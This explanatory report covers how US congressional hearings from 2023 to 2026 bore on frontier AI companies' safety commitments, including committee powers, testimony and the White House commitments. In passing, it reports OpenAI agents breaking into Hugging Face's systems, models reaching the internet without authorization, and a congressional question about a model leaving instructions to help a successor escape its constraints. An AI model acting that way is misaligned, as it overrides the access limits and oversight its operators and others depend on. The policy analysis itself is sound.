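# How congressional hearings have shaped frontier AI companies' safety commitments

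## What a congressional hearing can do, and how to tell whether it changed anything

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the United States Congress questions witnesses, usually in public. House and Senate committees have held hearings on artificial intelligence since May 2023. Much of the questioning concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Over the same years, these companies have made a series of promises about testing, security and the protection of young users. The hearings may not be the reason, because the companies were also dealing with lawsuits, news reports and pressure from the White House, any of which could have prompted the promises.

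A committee cannot fine a company or order it to change a product. Its power to investigate comes from Congress's power to make laws. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a committee may investigate subjects on which Congress could legislate, and in 1975 it added that the inquiry needs "no predictable end result". A hearing therefore does not have to lead to a bill to be lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) lists drawing public attention to an issue as one purpose of oversight.

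Most of that guide concerns government agencies. Its lessons largely carry over to private firms, but Congress has much less leverage over them. Congress sets an agency's budget and powers, and the Senate confirms many of its leaders. With a private company, a committee can mainly use publicity, its power to demand evidence, and the prospect of a law.

### Who calls a hearing

Each chamber divides its work among standing committees, and a committee can compel testimony only on subjects within its jurisdiction. The majority party in the chamber holds the chairs, and the senior committee member from the other party is the ranking member. The chair picks the subject, the date and most of the witnesses. In the House, the minority may also call its own witnesses, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, an older guide to the chamber's procedure.

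The chair's own interests can matter as much as the party's. In March 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, convened "Less Hype, More Help", a hearing on how AI can improve Americans' lives (notice in Hill Heat, *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care*, 2026). Six months later Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, held "Rogue AI", a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Some hearings put very little pressure on a company. When Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the Senate in May 2025 after two years away, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers".

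Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about recent security incidents. He had to ask the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who controlled the schedule together with the Republican committee chairs. The lack of a hearing is therefore poor evidence that nobody in Congress cared, because it may reflect only which party controlled the schedule.

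Witnesses normally submit written testimony in advance, give a short opening statement and then take questions from members in turn, under a five-minute rule in the House. The written testimony has most of the detail. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the five-minute talk that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave at the "Rogue AI" hearing, and links to a longer written version. Google's written testimony from December 2025, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), described an internal team that constantly attacks the company's Gemini model to find security weaknesses. Such statements record what a company said it was already doing on a given date, which makes it harder to present an old practice as a new promise later.

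### The main AI hearings, May 2023 to December 2026

The first six hearings in the table form one series, "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held while Democrats had the Senate majority. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counted 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony across the series. Republicans chaired all the later hearings. The Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing was about "winning the AI race" (IAPP, *A view from DC*), and two chip and computing executives testified alongside Altman (Local 10, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). A few hearings had no company witnesses. A White House official testified at one (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*), and parents testified about ChatGPT at another (Bloomberg Government,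 2025, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*). The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* gives the official title of the June 2026 hearing, and the committee named all four witnesses afterwards (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the latest hearing, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Bracketed entries in the title column give the subject instead of an official title.

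| Date | Committee | Title | Chief witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Privacy, Technology, and the Law subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| July 25, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
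| September 12, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| January 10, 2024 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: The Future of Journalism | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast), Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Jeff Jarvis (CUNY) |
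| April 16, 2024 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), three heads of AI firms |
| September 17, 2024 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | (winning the AI race) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) |
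| September 10, 2025 | Senate Commerce, science subcommittee | AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan | Michael Kratsios (White House) |
| September 16, 2025 | Senate Judiciary, crime subcommittee | (harm to young users of chatbots) | Parents of young users |
| December 17, 2025 | House Homeland Security | (AI and cybersecurity) | Google, among others |
| March 3, 2026 | Senate Commerce, science subcommittee | Less Hype, More Help | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Brittany Ng (Siemens) |
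| June 4, 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | The AI Security Landscape | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor), Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) |
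| December 3, 2026 | Senate Banking | (chip smuggling and exports to China) | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |

The chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic appears three times in these fourteen rows, and only once after July 2023, so much of the public record is other people talking about the frontier developers.

### When a witness must come, and what lying risks

Most witnesses testify at a committee's invitation, which they can decline. Altman declined an invitation to the "Rogue AI" hearing, according to Hawley. To compel testimony or documents, a committee needs a subpoena. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent.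 On other Senate committees, a chair who cannot get that consent generally needs a committee vote, which the majority can win if its members vote together.

Committees often use a subpoena only as a backup. Mollman and Feldman reported that, around the time of Huang's hearing, the Banking Committee authorized one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used only if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

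Someone who receives a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. They can refuse, and then defend the refusal. From there Congress has two main routes:

- In a criminal contempt case, the full House or Senate ordinarily votes to refer the refusal to a federal prosecutor. A conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. But the executive branch maintains that it can choose whether to prosecute, and punishing a witness does not necessarily produce the documents.
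- In a civil suit, the committee asks a court to order compliance. This route is better suited to getting the information. In the Congress of 2023–24 the Senate approved a suit of this kind against the head of Steward Health Care, a private hospital company.

Each chamber also has an old power to arrest and hold a witness itself, but neither seems to have used it since the 1930s.

A witness who lies to a committee risks prosecution even without taking an oath. Willfully false testimony under oath on a material matter is perjury. Most statements to committees are unsworn, but a separate law makes willfully false ones punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Justice Department also decides whether to prosecute these cases. These laws deter false statements of fact more than broken promises. An executive who tells senators that the company plans to run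 a certain test, then drops the plan a year later, has probably committed no crime unless the plan never existed.

### Letters, briefings and questions for the record

Most of the work of a congressional investigation happens outside the public hearing. The Congressional Research Service calls informal contacts, such as staff conversations and voluntary briefings, the "unseen but predominant" part of these investigations. Where a committee has the authority, its staff can also take depositions, which are private interviews under oath. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before his public hearing.

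After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. A company can draft its answers carefully, so they may be more exact than anything an executive says aloud. They can also take a long time to reach the public. For example, the printed record of the Commerce subcommittee's September 10, 2025 session is dated the following year (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Hearing 119-284*, 2026).

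An oversight letter is a written demand for answers or documents. Any member can send one, but it isn't binding unless a subpoena follows. Two days after parents testified in September 2025, Hawley wrote to Altman demanding documents about ChatGPT's risks to children, with an October deadline. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, several members of Congress sent letters. Ogles (2026), the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote of working with industry to understand the limits of security guardrails. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) raised possible negligence and objected that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. That September, senators from both parties sent separate demands, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

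OpenAI only partly answered Rep. Greg Casar's questions. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that key questions remained open, including how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorization. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier incidents in a footnote but declined to count them. Casar could not subpoena the company, but a committee chair who gets a similar answer may be able to.

### What a hearing might change

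"Commitment" covers several different things, and a hearing acts on each of them differently.

A company's internal policy sets rules for its own staff, such as who may approve a model's release, and outsiders may never see it change. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law directly enforces. The best-known set is the White House commitments, eight promises on testing, security and public trust that seven AI companies first made in July 2023. A company that breaks a public promise may still run into laws against deceptive business practices, which Ohm, a law professor, mentioned to the senators in September 2026 as one possible way to hold AI companies accountable. A safety framework is more specific. It states publicly which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework itself and can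 change it.

Laws bind companies whether they agree or not. Both chambers of Congress must pass a federal law, and the president normally has to sign it. Hearings are a regular part of preparing one. State legislatures don't need Congress's approval to pass their own laws, so a congressional hearing can influence them only indirectly, for instance by putting evidence on record or by showing that Congress is unlikely to act soon. Congress can also pass a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

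### Four tests of cause

A hearing caused a change if the change would otherwise have been weaker, come later, or not happened at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the hearing, so the judgment has to rest on indirect evidence. Four tests can help in making it.

The first test is whether the change came after the committee held or announced the hearing. The announcement counts because companies prepare for hearings. A change can easily pass this test by chance. Suppose a company revises its safety policies six times a year at regular intervals. About half of all hearings would then have a revision in the month after them, even if the hearings had no effect on the company. The test can also wrongly rule a hearing out, since a company may be in private contact with committee staff weeks before the public announcement.

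The next thing to check is whether the company's commitment matches what members asked for. A match means little if they asked only for "more safety," and more if the request was precise. In their August 2026 letters, for example, House Democrats asked whether an AI model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. If a developer began reporting on exactly that soon afterwards, it would be hard to explain as coincidence.

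The third test is to look for other causes that could explain the same change. These are nearly always present in oversight, because Congress often responds to problems that outsiders have found. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these cases "fire alarms", as distinct from "police patrols", in which Congress routinely checks on agencies. The Congressional Research Service cites the deaths of veterans on hospital waiting lists in 2014 as an example of a fire alarm. CNN and an inspector general reported on the problem, and congressional investigations and a new law followed. Anyone studying reform at those hospitals would have to separate the effect of the investigations from that of the reports that prompted them. The same difficulty arises whenever a committee summons an AI company after a scandal.

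The last kind of evidence is the participants' own account of why they acted. It can settle a case, but everyone involved has a stake. Senators like to take credit, while a company may prefer to say it had planned the change all along. An internal email from before the announcement is stronger evidence than either side's press release, and an admission that embarrasses the person making it is also strong evidence.

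The tests can give different results, as an invented case shows. A newspaper reports that a developer gave outside testers only three days with its new model. On March 1 the developer's largest customer, a bank, threatens to leave unless testers get thirty days with future models. The developer agrees in a private contract on March 10. On March 20 a Senate subcommittee, unaware of the contract, announces a hearing for April 15 and calls for thirty days of outside testing. On April 14 the developer publicly promises thirty days, and its chief executive begins the next day's testimony by describing the promise.

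The promise passes the first two tests but fails the third, because the bank had already obtained the thirty days before the subcommittee announced anything. The hearing probably does explain the date. An executive about to testify on camera has good reason to announce something first, because it is much more comfortable to tell senators that the company has acted than that it is looking into the matter, and the announcement may make a bill seem less urgent. The hearing may also have turned a private contract term into a public promise, which is a real effect, though smaller than the headlines would suggest. If the developer had also promised to publish the testers' findings, which the senators had requested and the bank had not, the case for crediting the hearing with that part would be much stronger.

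## What companies and critics told Congress, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators to regulate his own company at the first AI hearing, on May 16, 2023. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large corporations ever pleading for regulation before (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Two years later, Altman warned a different Senate committee against much the same kind of rules.

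Testimony is good evidence of what a company was willing to ask for in public on a particular day, but much weaker evidence of how the company behaved, because senators can rarely check an answer during the hearing.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In his opening statement Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for AI models above "a threshold of capabilities". He became more specific when Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. His full answer is in the official text of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*:

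- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and it could take the license away.
- A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. One of them would check whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Senator Lindsey Graham, another Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license. He asked whether the threat of being put out of business would give companies a reason to behave. Altman agreed that an agency should have that power.

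Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be based on the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. He gave examples only when Ossoff pressed him: a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and one that can help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for startups, open-source developers and independent researchers.

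Senator Mazie Hirono, also a Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023. His offer was therefore less generous than it sounded, because he was accepting strict control of systems that OpenAI had not yet built. Under his plan, the company could apparently have kept selling GPT-4, its best model at the time, without a license.

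### What Marcus and Montgomery wanted

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the leading approach to AI, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. He called for public money for research on making AI trustworthy, and for outside scientists to get access to models before the public does. In the longer run, he favored a cabinet-level U.S. organization and a neutral international body for AI safety research, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

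Marcus and Altman both wanted a new agency and a check before release, but they differed on what would trigger the check. Marcus was worried about any product that reaches 100 million people without outside review, which would have included the popular chatbots of 2023. Altman's threshold depended on capabilities, and he expected it to apply to later models.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess the effects of those uses, including bias, and consumers would have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. Graham asked her whether AI needed its own agency, and she said, "I don't think so." She allowed that some tools might need a license. Later in the hearing Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat,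 asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency that monitors AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. The two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that a witness's reply to a leading question may not reflect the company's settled policy.

### Senators had their own ideas

Hawley doubted that an agency would work because, in his view, regulators usually end up serving the industries they supervise. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, and said that clearer laws on AI and consumer protection would be good. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

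Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years. He supported new rules but warned that even a new agency would be no match for the companies without its own money and scientists. In his opening remarks, he said companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He added that the industry did not have to wait for Congress and that he hoped it would act voluntarily. The companies made their promises at the White House two months later.

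### What Altman said about OpenAI itself

Altman said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. He also said the company did not train on data that business customers sent through its programming interface, and that it kept that data for 30 days to enforce its safety rules. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never," though he preferred subscriptions.

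These answers vary widely in how much they commit OpenAI to. Altman's statement about GPT-5 described a plan, which OpenAI remained free to change. The 30-day limit was a claim about existing practice that an auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked, but a senator with seven minutes for questions could not. On advertising, Altman ruled nothing out. On some of the harder questions, he offered to write to the senators later, for instance to give Kennedy a longer list of dangerous-capability tests. The transcript records these offers, but finding out whether he followed through would require checking the senators' files.

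### Anthropic and two academics, July 2023

Blumenthal's subcommittee held another hearing on AI on July 25, four days after the White House commitments. He praised the companies' promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the hearing. He also used them to argue for legislation, saying that if companies could agree to security testing and transparency, those goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation.

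Blumenthal thought both parties could support a set of core rules. Companies doing high-risk AI development would need licenses, and outsiders or a new agency would test and audit their models. The law would limit the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare. Companies would have to label AI-generated material and give researchers access to data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent much of his opening statement on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that AI tools could already fill in a few of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. Anthropic had briefed government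 officials, but the public forecast was based on the company's account of its own research, and the senators had no independent estimate to compare it with.

Amodei made three recommendations. The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. New models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, with outside parties and national security experts in government doing some of the testing. And because the science of testing was still immature, Congress should fund it, partly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Like Altman, he wanted a mandatory check before release, but his recommendations did not include a licensing agency.

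The other two witnesses went further. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for licenses, independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to research defenses against AI that escapes human control. Most immediately, he suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models for anyone to download, because people could cheaply retrain them to spread disinformation.

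Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes a decade of research on how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. At the hearing, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, backed licensing, outside testing and a national agency. He also proposed that people have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He wanted developers to be required to build in a kill switch and use it if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did three years later.

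Russell also wanted the government to force rule-breaking systems off the market. FedScoop (2023) reported his warning that no government agency could match the resources going into AI. Blumenthal had raised a similar worry in May, but Russell's approach would put more of the burden on developers. He told the senators that developers could not excuse themselves by saying they were unable to stop a language model from defaming people or helping terrorists.

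### Did the industry set the terms of debate?

Leach, who studied the "Oversight of AI" series, argues that the technology industry shaped how senators understood AI and what they thought the government could do about it. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of their testimony and grouped them into themes. The analysis draws on two theorists of power: Steven Lukes, who wrote about how the powerful can influence what other people take their own interests to be, and Langdon Winner, who wrote about how early beliefs about a technology affect the way society governs it.

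Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators repeated:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but could not do so yet. In July Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.
- The spread of AI is inevitable. Blumenthal did not believe a pause in development would happen, although he knew that experts had called for one.
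- American AI companies advance American values, especially against China. Leach calls this "AI nationalism".

Leach argues that together these ideas made strict limits look impossible or un-American and drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and heavy energy use.

The count of industry witnesses is less reliable than the rest of the study. Leach describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry in the abstract, and counts ten of sixteen in the main text. But the appendix lists 21 people and classes only eight of them, or 38 percent, as purely tech industry. Including three more who combine industry with academia or ethics research raises the share to 52 percent. It reaches 62 percent only if Helen Toner and William Saunders, who had left the industry, are also counted.

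Some witnesses with industry ties also criticized the companies. Leach's appendix puts Marcus partly in the industry category, presumably because he had founded AI companies. Marcus told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to asking for trust they had not earned.

The order of events is a bigger problem for Leach's argument that senators picked up these ideas from the witnesses, because in several of Leach's examples the senators spoke first. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks in May 2023, before Altman or anyone else had testified. Durbin's list of AI's benefits, which Leach quotes, also came before any testimony. Leach pairs Booker's remark that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle with a similar line from William Dally of Nvidia, but Booker made his in May 2023 and Dally did not testify until September, according to Miller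 (2023), in *Transcript*.

This evidence does not rule out industry influence. At the May hearing, Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for having met privately with senators, and Booker mentioned his earlier conversations with Altman. Senators may have picked up the ideas in those meetings or from the companies' publicity. If so, the influence came before the hearings, and a study of transcripts cannot detect it.

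One reader can also establish only so much. Leach writes from an openly critical standpoint and gives representative passages without counting how often each idea came up or how often a senator rejected it. The study also places one of Dally's remarks in the first hearing, where he was not a witness. Another reader could have made the senators' distrust of the companies a theme. In July 2023 Hawley said it would be dystopian for one, two or three corporations to control AI. He then questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports had put at $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company. Amodei said that sounded "broadly correct".

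Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would limit the companies' power. The exchanges on licensing contradict this, since Altman accepted that an agency could shut a company down and Blumenthal put licensing at the top of his list. But Leach is right that a pause got little consideration. Blumenthal and Booker dismissed the idea in May, and even Marcus, who had signed the open letter calling for one, agreed it was unrealistic.

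The witness list supports Leach in another way. None of the 21 witnesses in the series came from a labor union, although Blumenthal called the loss of jobs perhaps his biggest nightmare. No worker who cleans up ChatGPT's output testified either, although in July Hawley put a newspaper article about the toll on those workers into the record.

A narrower charge is that OpenAI wanted licensing because it would hurt smaller rivals. At the May hearing, Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only the big companies could follow them. Altman had just said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Congress never enacted the licensing Altman proposed, but that is limited evidence against industry influence, because by 2025 OpenAI no longer wanted a mandatory check before release and Congress's inaction suited it.

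### From licenses to "sensible regulation"

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a hostile post by the blogger thezvi, gives a more detailed account that mixes direct quotation with satirical paraphrase. According to a news summary it quotes, Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. When Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked about the much milder idea of having NIST set standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

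When Senator Brian Shatz, a Democrat, asked Altman whether having no regulation would suit him, Altman said that some policy was good and compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that someone else has done the safety testing. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. Montgomery had proposed a similar approach in 2023, when Altman was asking for much stricter regulation.

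The table compares the main requests.

| Witness and date | Checks before release | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI), May 2023 | Mandatory safety tests and independent audits | New agency that grants and withdraws licenses |
| Marcus (New York University), May 2023 | Safety review like that for medicines | Agency with power to recall products; funding for safety research |
| Montgomery (IBM), May 2023 | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Rules for uses of AI, building on existing regulators |
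| Amodei (Anthropic), July 2023 | Mandatory safety tests, some by outsiders and government experts | Secure AI supply chain; funding for NIST and research on testing |
| Bengio (Mila), July 2023 | Duty to evaluate and reduce harm; independent audits | Licenses; research on safety and on defenses against rogue AI |
| Russell (Berkeley), July 2023 | Outside testing and licensing | National agency; kill switch; forced recalls; right to know when dealing with a machine |
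| Altman (OpenAI), May 2025 | Called a vetting requirement "disastrous" | "Sensible regulation"; NIST standards helpful but unnecessary |

Altman told Schatz that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He had already raised this worry in May 2023, when Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat, asked about the dangers of creating an agency. Altman first answered that it might slow American companies and let China get ahead. By 2025 he seemed to consider that danger greater than the ones that had led him to propose licensing.

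Altman also faced a different audience in 2025. In 2023 the senators repeatedly brought up their failure to regulate social media. In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered a choice between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies". The national race, one of Leach's three themes, dominated that hearing, and thezvi counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk. Altman's requests suited the chair on both occasions. He may have adapted his message to the committee, but OpenAI's commercial interests could also explain the requests, and two appearances are too few to tell which explanation is right.

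Anthropic stayed closer to one of its earlier requests. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark testified before the House select committee on competition with China in support of strict chip export controls, in line with Amodei's first recommendation.

In June 2026 Altman was still arguing against government approval before a model's release. By September AI companies were calling for mandatory rules again. Blumenthal had noted in 2023 that such calls can mean very little, because many industries favor regulation in general and then object to every actual rule. Altman's 2023 proposal was unusual because it would have let an agency stop a release. Later calls for mandatory rules would match it only if they included that power.

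## From the 2023 hearings to the first voluntary commitments

Seven AI companies made their first joint safety promises at the White House on July 21, 2023, 66 days after Altman asked senators to license his industry. The promises included outside testing, which Altman, Marcus and Blumenthal had all called for at the hearing, but not licensing. The hearing may not have led to the testing promise, because the White House had been asking some of the same companies for similar things since April.

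| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late April 2023 | A White House adviser asks AI executives to consider watermarking |
| May 4, 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets four chief executives |
| May 16, 2023 | Altman, Marcus and Montgomery testify to the Senate |
| June 9, 2023 | The press reports that commitments are in preparation |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
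| July 25, 2023 | Amodei, Bengio and Russell testify |
| July 26, 2023 | Four companies announce the Frontier Model Forum |
| September 12, 2023 | Eight more companies sign; Microsoft and Nvidia executives testify |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its safety framework |
| October 27, 2023 | Companies publish safety policies at Britain's request |
| November 1–2, 2023 | Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
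| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its safety framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its safety framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |

### Before the hearing

At the end of April 2023, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met privately with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies at a security conference in San Francisco. According to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, she urged them to consider watermarking AI-generated material so that people or software could recognize it. She also wanted them to be more open about training data and to share what they learned about safety instead of competing on it. This account comes from an unnamed administration official, so it is weaker evidence than a document from April would be.

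On May 4 Harris and senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and President Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) listed three main subjects: openness with policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate whether AI systems are safe, and protection against attackers. The July commitments cover all three. By then the four companies, along with Nvidia, Stability AI and Hugging Face, had also agreed to let hackers test their models in public at the DEF CON convention that August, SecurityWeek reported.

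In his written testimony for the May 16 hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI was looking forward to announcing "meaningful steps" on risk together with the administration. OpenAI's online copy is dated June 22, but in it Altman places the White House meeting "earlier this month", so he evidently wrote the passage in May. He was therefore expecting a joint announcement before any senator questioned him at the hearing, although the passage doesn't show that anyone had drafted one.

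By June 9, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had said in an interview that companies were stepping forward with "commitments that we're working on right now". According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), the administration chose a voluntary approach partly because it feared that regulation would take too long.

### The eight promises

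The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Test their models for dangerous abilities and harmful behavior, using both their own staff and outside experts. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
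2. Share information about dangers, and about tricks for getting around safeguards, with each other and with governments. They would set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside attackers and from their own employees.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell when audio or images are AI-generated.
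6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support training for students and workers.

The eighth promise was easy to make, because building useful AI was already the companies' business.

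The voluntary commitments that concern particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than "any currently released models", a group that included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The chatbots that had alarmed the senators were therefore exempt, as they apparently would have been under Altman's licensing plan. The word "currently" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every later model more powerful than GPT-4. If it means the time of each new release, they cover only a model more powerful than all those already released.

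The other clause concerns time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

Outsiders quickly found gaps in the commitments. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that there were no benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept the pledge, and that the White House could not say when anyone would check. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) noted that the companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them, and that no outside group had to approve a release. Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but also said it needed legislation (Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023)).

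The official fact sheet also described broader commitments than the full text. In the fact sheet, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would help users know when "content" is AI-generated. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the full text leaves out writing. They also identified a more basic omission, that the companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Nor did the companies set a rule for when to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant, so a common rule would have required some companies to change their position.

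It is unclear how much of this was new. A New York Times report, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected the promises. Altman's written testimony supports this view for OpenAI. He had described outside testing of GPT-4, controls against insider threats and a new bounty program for security flaws, which correspond to the first, third and fourth promises. But FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that a White House official told reporters some commitments would change what companies did. Watermarking and the forum are the most likely examples.

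### What the senators asked for and what they got

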